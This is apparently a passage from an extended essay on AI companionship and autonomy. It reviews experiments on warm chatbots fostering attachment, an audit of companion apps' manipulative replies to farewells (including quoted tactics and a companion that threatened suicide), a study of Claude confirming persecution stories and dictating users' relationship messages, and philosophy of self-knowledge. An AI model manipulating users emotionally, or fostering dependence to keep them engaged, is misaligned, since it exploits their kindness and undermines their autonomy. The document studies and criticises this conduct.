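| The AI was engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| The AI was helpful | 0.2, not significant | No clear change in the lead |
| The AI understood them and they felt connected to it | 10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| They were likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Lead measured at the end |

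The warm versions lost 62% of their initial lead in engagingness, but over half of that change came from people finding the cold versions, which weren't designed to befriend them, more engaging over time. The warm versions' ratings fell by only about three points out of 100, and the cold versions' ratings rose by slightly more.

Participants' end-of-week sadness rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. After the last session, the researchers told them the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time. Of those who had talked to the AI every weekday, 44% said goodbye, compared with about 28% in a parallel study where people had talked to it once. This suggests that repeated contact builds attachment, although people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. The goodbyes are weaker evidence that warmth builds attachment.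 A moderately warm version got the most, but the coldest version also got many, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant.

The dose of 0.5 also produced the most attachment on the other measures and was the most engaging. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine put them off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth was increasing. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level that produced the most attachment. In another five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers encouraged 89 people to use commercial AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot for social and emotional conversations. Their reported attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage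 points.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, can feel more and more driven to play while enjoying it less.

The researchers estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week.

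| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

Kirk and colleagues call it a sign of dependency when wanting rises while liking falls. They estimate that this would happen to one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11.

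The classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point is counted the same as someone in real trouble. It therefore does not show that 23% of participants became dependent. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

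Even a mild separation of wanting from liking matters for whether a preference is a person's own. Suppose Ruth talks to a companion chatbot every evening. While she enjoys the conversations, she has a reason to continue, and would presumably stop if they became dull. If she enjoys them less each week but misses them more, her desire no longer depends on what first attracted her. She begins to resemble the addict in Frankfurt's account of autonomy. The resemblance is incomplete, because his addict wishes he didn't want the drug, and Kirk and colleagues did not report whether participants wished to be free of their attachment.

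Falling enjoyment doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Couples often lose the excitement of their first months and become more attached, without their love seeming any less their own. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a good relationship something else grows as the excitement fades. In their experiment, participants felt less understood over time. Warm versions of the chatbot slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank, and after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. On average, then, participants had no obvious new reason for their growing attachment.

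The measure of wanting is the weakest part of the argument. Being sad that something is over is different from seeking it out, and the researchers could not observe who would have come back unprompted because they paid participants to talk to the AI each weekday.

The answers about future companionship are better evidence of a changed preference. Random assignment lets researchers compare what people wanted with what they would probably have wanted after a month with a colder chatbot, which nobody could do for Ruth and her video feed. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on these answers a month later, so the change seems to need repeated contact. The change was small, and the researchers measured it as the experiment ended. It may also depend partly on changed beliefs, since the warm versions made people see their AI as more of a friend, by 14 points, and made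 them slightly more inclined to believe AI systems are conscious.

A chatbot could encourage liking or wanting, depending on what its company rewards. Ratings collected after a single conversation reward liking, but they overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Training on how often people return would reward wanting, even in people who no longer enjoyed the conversations.

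### Replies to a goodbye

A company that wants people to stay longer can also act when they try to leave. People who treat software as a companion often announce that they are going, which users of a video app don't do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports explicit farewells in 12 to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

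The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot before saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used such pressure.

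De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | A wish for a calm day | – | 16 seconds |
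| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user in role play | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
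| Ignoring the farewell | – | 3% | Not tested |

The paper's abstract describes an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. That figure is roughly right for the number of messages people sent, but the time they stayed increased at most about sixfold.

People stayed for the hint because they were curious, and the other tactics drew replies partly because they made people angry. Enjoyment did not seem to explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative farewell. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Part of the increase in engagement was therefore time people spent trying to leave.

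In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. That might discourage companies from using the cruder tactics. The hint is more worrying, because it kept people longest and only 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively, compared with 33% for the role-played restraint. A company that tested farewells for their effect on engagement would probably choose the hint, which people objected to least.

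The audit doesn't show that any company has done this. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish's result suggests that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, which is plausible. But PolyBuzz and Talkie let people chat with invented characters, and a language model playing a lover may beg someone to stay because it was trained on many stories in which lovers do so. By Pepp and colleagues' standard, the replies are manipulative if the apps produce them partly because they keep people talking. Establishing that would need the companies' training and testing records.

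Real users report similar behaviour. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) is a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common this is, but the participants cared about these relationships, so the pressure was probably harder to dismiss than in a 15-minute experiment with a stranger.

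### Relief and loneliness

Many people say that these relationships help them. *The Rise of AI Companions*, from Imagining the Digital Future, quotes respondents to a 2026 survey who considered AI a friend. One said it understood their hardships, gave them advice and "does not judge me". Another trusted it because it knew who they were. Experimental evidence supports some of this. A short session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Moen (2026), *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence summary from the app maker Veisund. That is a real benefit for someone who is lonely in the middle of the night and has nobody to call.

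The effects over a longer period are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

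Participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent slightly less time with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, something else, such as the season, could have caused either change. At a given amount of daily use, both voices led to slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text did. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than a free choice of topic did, but less dependence. These effects were tiny, at most 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.11 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

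The result for personal topics seems to conflict with the British experiment, where people who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI more. This may be because the studies used different comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with political debates, whereas Fang and colleagues compared conversations about set personal questions with open-ended ones, in which people could bring up whatever was troubling them.

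The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they were at the start. But participants chose how much to use it. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot. Moen describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. This pattern is consistent with loneliness and chatbot use reinforcing each other, but a study without random assignment can't prove that they do.

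In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, a comparison that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again.

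Most of these people used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and without it they asked other people for help. Attachment therefore probably had little to do with their extra loneliness while using AI. An assistant can reduce human contact just because it is more convenient than asking a colleague, even if it never flatters users or begs them to stay. Nobody has yet reported a comparable trial with people who use AI mainly for companionship, who might feel relief or grief when they stop.

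### When is attachment manipulation?

Attachment alone isn't manipulation, since people also become attached to houses and to characters in novels. A chatbot isn't manipulative just for being pleasant, either. The farewell tactics are a much clearer case, because the user has already decided to leave and the hint at one more thing keeps her there whether or not there is anything worth hearing.

A chatbot's claim to need her is different, because it would be a good reason to stay if it were true. But in the steering experiment, the same model sounded devoted or indifferent depending on one number the researchers chose, so what it says is poor evidence of whether it needs anyone. A companion that makes such a claim to keep her talking is exploiting her kindness, probably with a falsehood.

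The moderately warm assistant is harder to judge. It never pleads with Ruth, and she knows that it is a program and its makers chose its tone. She probably doesn't know that a month of conversations could make her want more AI companionship. Her attachment looks like a side effect if the company chose that tone because people find it pleasant, but the case for calling it manipulation is strong if the company kept the tone because attached customers don't cancel.

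Her own approval can't settle the matter, just as Bob's couldn't after he became a believer. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of regular users of companion chatbots, identifies a group of "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who scored among the highest for problematic use. But it would be presumptuous to dismiss what such people say about their own lives, especially if they have few other sources of comfort. Their approval would be more convincing if they still gave it after some time away from the chatbot, knowing how the company had tuned it and why.

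Attachment also gives the company power over the user, even if it never meant to create the attachment. A software update can change a companion's character overnight. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when this happens, and De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions when Replika removed its erotic role play. A company could presumably use people's attachment to sell them things or influence their opinions. Kirk and colleagues had their chatbots ask participants each week to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results might show whether attached people are easier to persuade, but Kirk and colleagues left them for a separate paper.

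Longer studies would need to let participants stop whenever they liked, so that researchers could record both how often they came back and how sad they were to leave. Researchers would have to measure enjoyment separately, and ask participants before the relationship, during it and after a break whether they wanted it in their lives. They would also need a group without a chatbot and enough participants to detect serious harm to a small minority.

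Research on human attachment suggests another measure. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists four signs of attachment: staying close to someone, feeling distress when separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world independently. Existing experiments have concentrated on distress and reliance. Measuring the fourth sign would better distinguish a companion that helps a shy person make friends from one that replaces friends.

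An experiment that made lonely people attached to a chatbot for a year and then took it away would be hard to justify. Companies could run a safer one on existing users by randomly giving some of them a companion that simply says goodbye when they leave. If those users spent less time on the app and were just as happy with it, the old farewells had been keeping people on the app without giving them anything they valued.

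## Machines that predict people better than people predict themselves

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year leaves a detailed record of her moods, quarrels and plans. A company could use that record to predict what she will say or do, and some of its predictions might be better than her own. The predictions could then conflict with her own account of what she wants. People normally resolve such conflicts by taking the person's word. If she says she wants to go home, nobody asks her for evidence. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for a person's standing to say what she believes, wants or intends, and a sufficiently accurate machine seems to threaten it.

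### How good are the predictions?

AI models are good at working out what people are trying to hide. AISI ran a game in which 35 models had to guess hidden facts across 5,060 conversations. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen describes earlier deduction games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

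But the games test whether a model can discover a secret that the player already knows, so they can't show that it understands her better than she understands herself. The same is true of inferring a goal that someone has but hasn't mentioned, which AISI has also studied.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a language model to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered a long survey of social attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money, and they repeated all three two weeks later. The researchers gave the model what each person had said in the interview and told it to answer as that person would, without showing it the person's answers to the questions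 it had to predict. They have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

| How the survey answers were predicted | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

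The 2024 version became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, not that they matched 85% of people's answers. Dividing by people's own consistency raises any method's score. On the newer figures, the best simulation would score 92% by this measure, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. A more informative result is that the best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between always choosing the most common answer and people reproducing their own answers.

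The interviews did not help predict choices in the money games, such as how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own earlier choices. The simulated players also stuck too closely to the choices that earned them the most. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Simulations built from more than 500 survey answers per person matched 71.7% of answers but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

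A program may predict survey answers well while using little information about the individual. Suppose people give a statement an average rating of 70 out of 100, and Ruth gives it 90. A program that predicts 70 for everybody is off by 20 points for her and closer for most other people, although it uses no information about any of them. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) removed this advantage by subtracting the average answer to each question and checking how well models predicted what was left. In all four datasets, predicting the average was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

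Over 60% of the remaining variation around the average persisted when the same people answered the same questions about four weeks later, so most of it was not noise. Most of this lasting variation was specific to both the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but can't stand coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The model recovered about a quarter on questions about government policies and less than a hundredth on the rest. A simple statistical formula using the same personal records did two to three times as well as the model, although it also had other people's answers to the questions. The records therefore contained information that the model had not used.

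These results are less favourable than those of Park and colleagues, who used a newer model and a long interview, and whose survey asked a lot about politics and religion, where models may do best. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict personality from people's writing, also found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. Low average error therefore doesn't show that a model has predicted an individual.

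None of these simulations matched people's own consistency. The studies also didn't ask people to predict their own future answers or behaviour, so they didn't compare a machine's predictions about someone with that person's own. A machine might well predict better where people are bad at forecasting themselves, such as how often they will use a gym membership.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

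In his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways people can answer a question about their own minds. They can find out from the evidence, as they would with anybody else, or they can make up their minds by weighing the reasons for and against. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky rather than a record of my past beliefs about rain, and I settle what I believe by judging whether it will rain.

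Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from her analyst's interpretations and her own behaviour, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she considers whether that person did betray her, she may conclude that he didn't. What she has learned about herself may be true, but she knows it as she might know it about a stranger, and she can report the feeling without being able to endorse it.

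If Moran is right, part of first-person authority doesn't depend on being the best observer of oneself. A machine could predict every decision a person makes and still not make any of them for her. This defence has limits, because people can't decide by reasoning whether they are hungry or dread Monday. They have to notice these feelings, and a machine might detect them first. Many questions about what someone wants require both deciding and noticing.

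### Does Martin want to leave his job?

Martin, a 44-year-old surveyor, asks a model with access to his messages whether he wants to leave his job. The model answers that he does, noting that he has looked at job advertisements on 31 evenings this year, is irritable on Sundays, and hasn't written anything cheerful about work since March.

Martin could take this as evidence. He may have been telling himself that he was only tired, but tiredness doesn't easily explain 31 evenings. He also got a new manager in March, so perhaps he wants a different manager and not a different job. Even if the model is right about his state of mind, he still has to consider whether leaving would be a good idea. He might conclude that the work is worthwhile and that he wants to escape it because of one bad year.

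If he takes the answer as advice, he still needs an argument for resigning, which a record of his bad moods does not provide by itself. Advice would have to address his pension, his daughter's school and what else he could do, so that he could accept or dispute each point. If it persuaded him, he would have his own reasons for leaving, which he could explain to his wife and would reconsider if the facts changed.

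If he takes the model's answer as a verdict, he treats the question of whether he wants to leave as settled. He tells his wife that apparently he wants to leave, and when she asks why, he can only tell her what the model answered. He is in much the same position as Moran's patient, but he is about to resign because of the answer. If a better manager arrives in June, he can't tell whether he still wants to leave without asking the model again.

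The answer could also be self-fulfilling. After hearing that he wants to leave, Martin stops volunteering for projects and starts to notice every irritation. His manager gives the interesting work to someone else. By October he does want to leave, so the forecast appears to have been right.

Suppose a model makes forecasts for 100 men like Martin, with these invented figures for what happens next:

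| What the model tells them | Leave within a year | Stay | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it privately predicts that they will stay | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| That they will stay | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| That they will leave | 85 | 15 | 85 |

Most of these men would have stayed if left alone, yet the model is right most often if it tells them all that they will leave. If its training rewarded correct forecasts, including those that came true because they were announced, it would have an influence incentive, much like a recommender that raises its score by making tastes easier to predict. The problem would also be hard to see from its accuracy record, because a model with 85 correct forecasts out of 100 seems to understand these men well.

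Some forecasts instead turn out wrong because people hear them. A man who is told that he will never have the nerve to resign may resign that afternoon. Researchers could separate prediction from influence by having the model make a forecast for each participant, showing a random half their forecasts and comparing what the two halves do. The simulation studies avoided this influence because participants never saw the model's predictions, but a product that tells people about themselves can't avoid it so easily.

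### Managing one's own mind

Victoria McGeer and Akeel Bilgrami, philosophers who have written about first-person authority, both discuss a worry about people who treat their own minds as objects to be managed. McGeer thinks that when someone says what she wants, she is partly committing herself to living up to it. If Martin says he wants to make his job work, he can help make that true by talking to his manager and ignoring job advertisements. His authority about what he wants is then a bit like that of someone making a promise, who can say what he will do because he is going to make sure he does it.

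In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), Bilgrami similarly holds that beliefs and desires, in the sense that matters here, are commitments rather than dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way, and an observer can detect one that the person has missed. A person can fail to live up to a commitment and criticise himself for it. Martin's 31 evenings are good evidence of a disposition, but they don't show what he is committed to. Similarly, a dieter who keeps going to the fridge may still be committed to his diet.

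Someone who gets used to looking at himself from outside may stop making commitments of this kind. Before saying that he'll stay, Martin checks the model's estimate of how likely that is. The estimate is 30%, so he doesn't say it, and without a commitment to live up to, he makes no effort to stay. He now only observes himself, with less data than the machine has. Because he stopped using his authority, it has weakened and the machine's forecasts have become more accurate.

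Managing oneself seems sensible when it serves a decision one has already made. People put the alarm clock across the room or ask a friend to keep them away from the casino. If Martin knows that he tends to give up in November, it seems foolish to ignore it, and a resolution that takes no account of his record is probably wishful thinking. The worry applies when a forecast takes the place of the decision. Neither philosopher shows how often that would happen, which depends on how people use AI systems.

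### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did next, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

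- a conversation could give the user a distorted picture of reality;
- the user leaves moral or other value judgements to the AI;
- the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and users handed over value judgements or actions to a severe degree even less often. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At a rate of one in 1,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases daily.

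In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. Some people had it write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. They seemed to send the messages mostly unchanged and come straight back for the next one. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

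Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds of disempowerment. People may rate emotional conversations more generously, and those who leave ratings aren't typical of all users. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments in which people preferred the chatbot that took their side. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so training a chatbot with it wouldn't reliably discourage such replies.

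Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". John Christman's test of autonomy would pick out these users because, on reflection, they felt alienated from their own actions. The study can't show how many others felt the same but never told Claude, or how many were content.

In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the kind of people who gave feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too.

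Deferring to an AI needn't be disempowering. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS, but still knows just as well where she wants to go. Writing about skilled work, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly argue in *Autonomy by Design* that a person can lose autonomy in one area while keeping it everywhere else, and that some of these losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if she and her AI tools now write better code together.

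In their analysis, autonomy within a skilled domain requires competence and values of one's own. Competence includes a sense of when to trust a tool and when to stop and think. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI systems seldom give such warnings. A wrong answer looks just like a right one, so people either trust the system too much or ignore it when they shouldn't.

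Skills can also fade or never develop. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors who had relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses, and auditors who had worked mainly with support software became worse at auditing. In another study, students gave good feedback on each other's work with help from an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic when they no longer had it. That study followed the students only briefly, so it may show only that they had depended on the tool and learned little from it.

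If working out what one wants is also partly a skill, both problems apply to Martin. He can't tell from the model's answer about him whether it has picked up something particular to him or is describing the average surveyor of 44. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that it would often be the average. He could catch this by comparing the answer with his own sense of what he wants, but that sense will be weaker if he has asked the model every time. This extends the analysis beyond professional skills, and there is no direct evidence yet that asking machines makes people lose the ability to tell what they want.

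### Friends and therapists

The obvious reply is that other people have always known some things about us better than we do. Martin's wife may have realised in April that he wanted to leave, and a good therapist notices what a patient keeps avoiding. Few people think that marriage or therapy takes away a person's authority on their own mind, so it isn't clear why a perceptive machine should.

The comparison holds as long as Martin treats the machine's answer as evidence or advice. It is useful for him to learn that he has looked at job advertisements on 31 evenings, whether a person or a computer counted them. Human forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as when a father keeps telling his son that he's no good at mathematics and the son ends up bad at it. Friends and family also have interests of their own, and Martin's wife may want him to keep the salary.

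The comparison with therapists fails because of what therapists are supposed to do with their knowledge. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to restore people's capacity to sense their own values and act on them. Buijsman and colleagues write that mental health professionals have a duty to help patients recover their autonomy. A therapist who told Martin that he wanted to leave and should resign on Friday would be doing the job badly, even if the diagnosis was correct. Some therapists encourage dependence, but their profession counts that as a failure. A company that earns money each time Martin comes back with another question about himself has no such reason to want him to manage alone, although it could build a model that first asks him what he thinks.

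Friends also respond differently from a predictive system when someone makes up his mind. Suppose Martin says he is going to stay and make the job work. A system that only predicts him treats this as one more piece of data, and perhaps a weak one given his record. His wife can take him at his word, help him keep to it and be annoyed with him if he doesn't. On McGeer's account, people come to have authority over their own minds partly by being held to what they say. A model could support Martin in a similar way, but only if its makers gave it some aim besides predicting him correctly.

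## What depends on not fully knowing oneself

Learning about his 31 evenings was useful to Martin, but some activities seem to go badly when people watch themselves doing them or find out why they do them. If so, even a perfectly accurate system that wasn't trying to manipulate anyone could do harm by showing people the truth about themselves.

### States that come only as by-products

The social theorist Jon Elster examined part of this problem in *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), a chapter from a reissue of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. These are states that come about only through actions people take for some other purpose. Sleep, spontaneity and unselfconsciousness are the usual examples. The argument has three steps:

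1. Someone who produces a state on purpose has that state in mind as a goal, and acts as she does because she expects it to produce the state.
2. Some states consist partly in having no such goal. An unselfconscious person isn't thinking about how she is, and a spontaneous one isn't following a plan.
3. So she can't be in the state while she is trying to produce it.

Elster describes two mistakes about these states. The moral fallacy is to aim at one because it would be good to have. The intellectual fallacy is to conclude that someone in such a state must have aimed at it. Suppose Ruth loses herself in a Chopin nocturne one evening. She commits the moral fallacy if she sits down the next evening to lose herself again, and her friend commits the intellectual fallacy if he asks what technique she used to do it.

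The argument is strongest for spontaneity, because trying to be spontaneous is close to a contradiction. Sleep is different, because there could be creatures that fall asleep by deciding to. Most people can't, and insomniacs make it harder by trying. Harvey describes exercises that aim to reduce insomniacs' monitoring for threats to sleep, one of them headed "If You Look for Trouble, You Find Trouble". Relaxation and modesty are somewhere between spontaneity and sleep.

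Elster considers the objection that people can get into these states indirectly. Ruth can't fall asleep by willing it, but she can take a pill. Pascal advised unbelievers to go to mass and take holy water until they believed. Such methods can work because the person no longer has to be thinking about the plan when the state begins. Mongin (2017) credits Elster with clarifying where manipulating oneself becomes impossible in principle, but once indirect methods count, it is hard to name a state that is entirely out of reach. Other people and AI systems can also produce these states. A system that put on a dull podcast at eleven might send Ruth to sleep without her trying.

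Mongin also explains Elster's distinction between doing something and bringing something about. A person who takes an apple because she prefers it isn't trying to cause a sensation in her mouth, whereas a business owner may well be trying to bring about a profit. The by-product argument applies only to people trying to bring about a state in themselves, so Ruth can try as hard as she likes to play the nocturne well. She can also know on Tuesday that she was absorbed on Monday, and even why, so the argument doesn't show that she must be ignorant of anything.

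### Ignorance, inattention and privacy

People who say that something depends on not knowing oneself could mean any of three conditions:

- ignorance: it works only while the person doesn't know what causes it or what it rests on;
- inattention: it works only while she isn't thinking about it, though she may know all about it before and afterwards;
- privacy: she may know about it and think about it, but other people must not see it.

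Good news about ourselves can be more convincing when we don't notice that we are producing it. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in cold water and led them to believe that a change in how long they could bear it was a sign of a healthy heart. The students' times tended to change in the supposedly healthy direction, although this could do nothing for their hearts. Most denied having tried to change them, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

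We can apply these conditions to other activities by imagining a wristband connected to an AI system that reads a person's inner states far better than any real device can. It can report each state as a number from 0 to 100, with a note of the likely cause. It can also tune these states, for instance by making her calmer or more confident. If an activity needs ignorance, any report will spoil it, however late. If it needs only inattention, a report the next morning will do no harm. If it needs privacy, the harm depends on who else gets the report.

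### Confidence

*Self-ignorance and Self-improvement* argues that confidence can depend on self-ignorance, and gives two examples. Joan wrongly thinks she is witty. Her confidence helps her reach her goals and become more like the person she wants to be, but she couldn't have it if she judged her wit accurately. Bill, a nerdy high school freshman, decides to bluff by acting confident when he asks a dazzling classmate, Suzy, to a dance. He knows from playing poker that he will bluff better if he doesn't think about the fact that he is bluffing. Suzy says yes, his confident manner keeps working, and eventually his confidence becomes real.

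Joan needs to be ignorant of how her jokes go down. If the wristband or a frank friend showed her, she would probably lose her confidence. Bill needs much less ignorance, although the paper treats him as self-ignorant too. He knows he is bluffing and only has to keep his mind off it. A message telling him he was bluffing would ruin his chances if it arrived as he walked up to Suzy, but by the following year it would be false.

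According to the paper, this doesn't always work. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal might convince himself that he could be a champion jockey, but he would learn otherwise in his first few races. Tuning would remove that check. Suzy could have turned Bill down, and his confidence lasted because people responded well to it. If the wristband had set his confidence to 90, it would have stayed there even if everyone avoided him. Confidence that rests on experience would survive any accurate report. Ruth, for example, believes she can play the nocturne to an audience because she has done it before.

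### Love and loyalty

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to do so, he has "one thought too many". She might have hoped that being his wife would be reason enough.

Williams used the phrase to object to a moral justification, but the philosophers Feldman and Hazlett have applied it to self-knowledge, in an example that Quassim Cassam discusses in *The Value of Self-Knowledge*. Sam has had an affair with a woman called Grace and is wondering whether to join her at her villa. In one version, he examines his feelings, concludes that he is in love and goes, while in the other he just goes. Feldman and Hazlett find the second Sam more authentic, because he is thinking about Grace rather than himself.

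Cassam is less sure. If Sam is normally careful, rushing off may be out of character, and might show a loss of self-control more than spontaneity. Romantic love may also be a special case, since nobody would think Sam more authentic for leaving philosophy on impulse to go into investment banking.

Even if Feldman and Hazlett are right about Grace, the example supports only paying less attention to oneself, not knowing less about oneself. A husband can know that he loves his wife, and can read about the biology of attachment. The knowledge does harm only if he is thinking about his love when he should be thinking about her. A wristband that showed his love at 71, down from 74 on Tuesday, would encourage him to do this all day, and he might start managing the number as John and Shelley managed their steps. Loyalty seems even more vulnerable to such monitoring than love, since a loyal person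 doesn't reconsider the commitment whenever the feeling weakens.

Some loves depend on ignorance. If Sam found out that he was drawn to Grace only because she had praised his papers, he might lose interest, which isn't obviously bad. Couples also need some privacy from each other. Sam may feel a flash of irritation that he would never act on, but if Grace could see it on a screen, he would have to explain it. Tuning could hold his love at 80 permanently, however Grace treated him, and she might reasonably wonder whether it was a response to her.

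### Values and lives that people can't yet imagine

Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to care about classical music, not just to get a good grade. She can't give a music lover's reasons, because she doesn't yet hear what a music lover hears. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that she has a partial idea of why the music is worth caring about, knows that it is partial, and expects to replace it with a better one.

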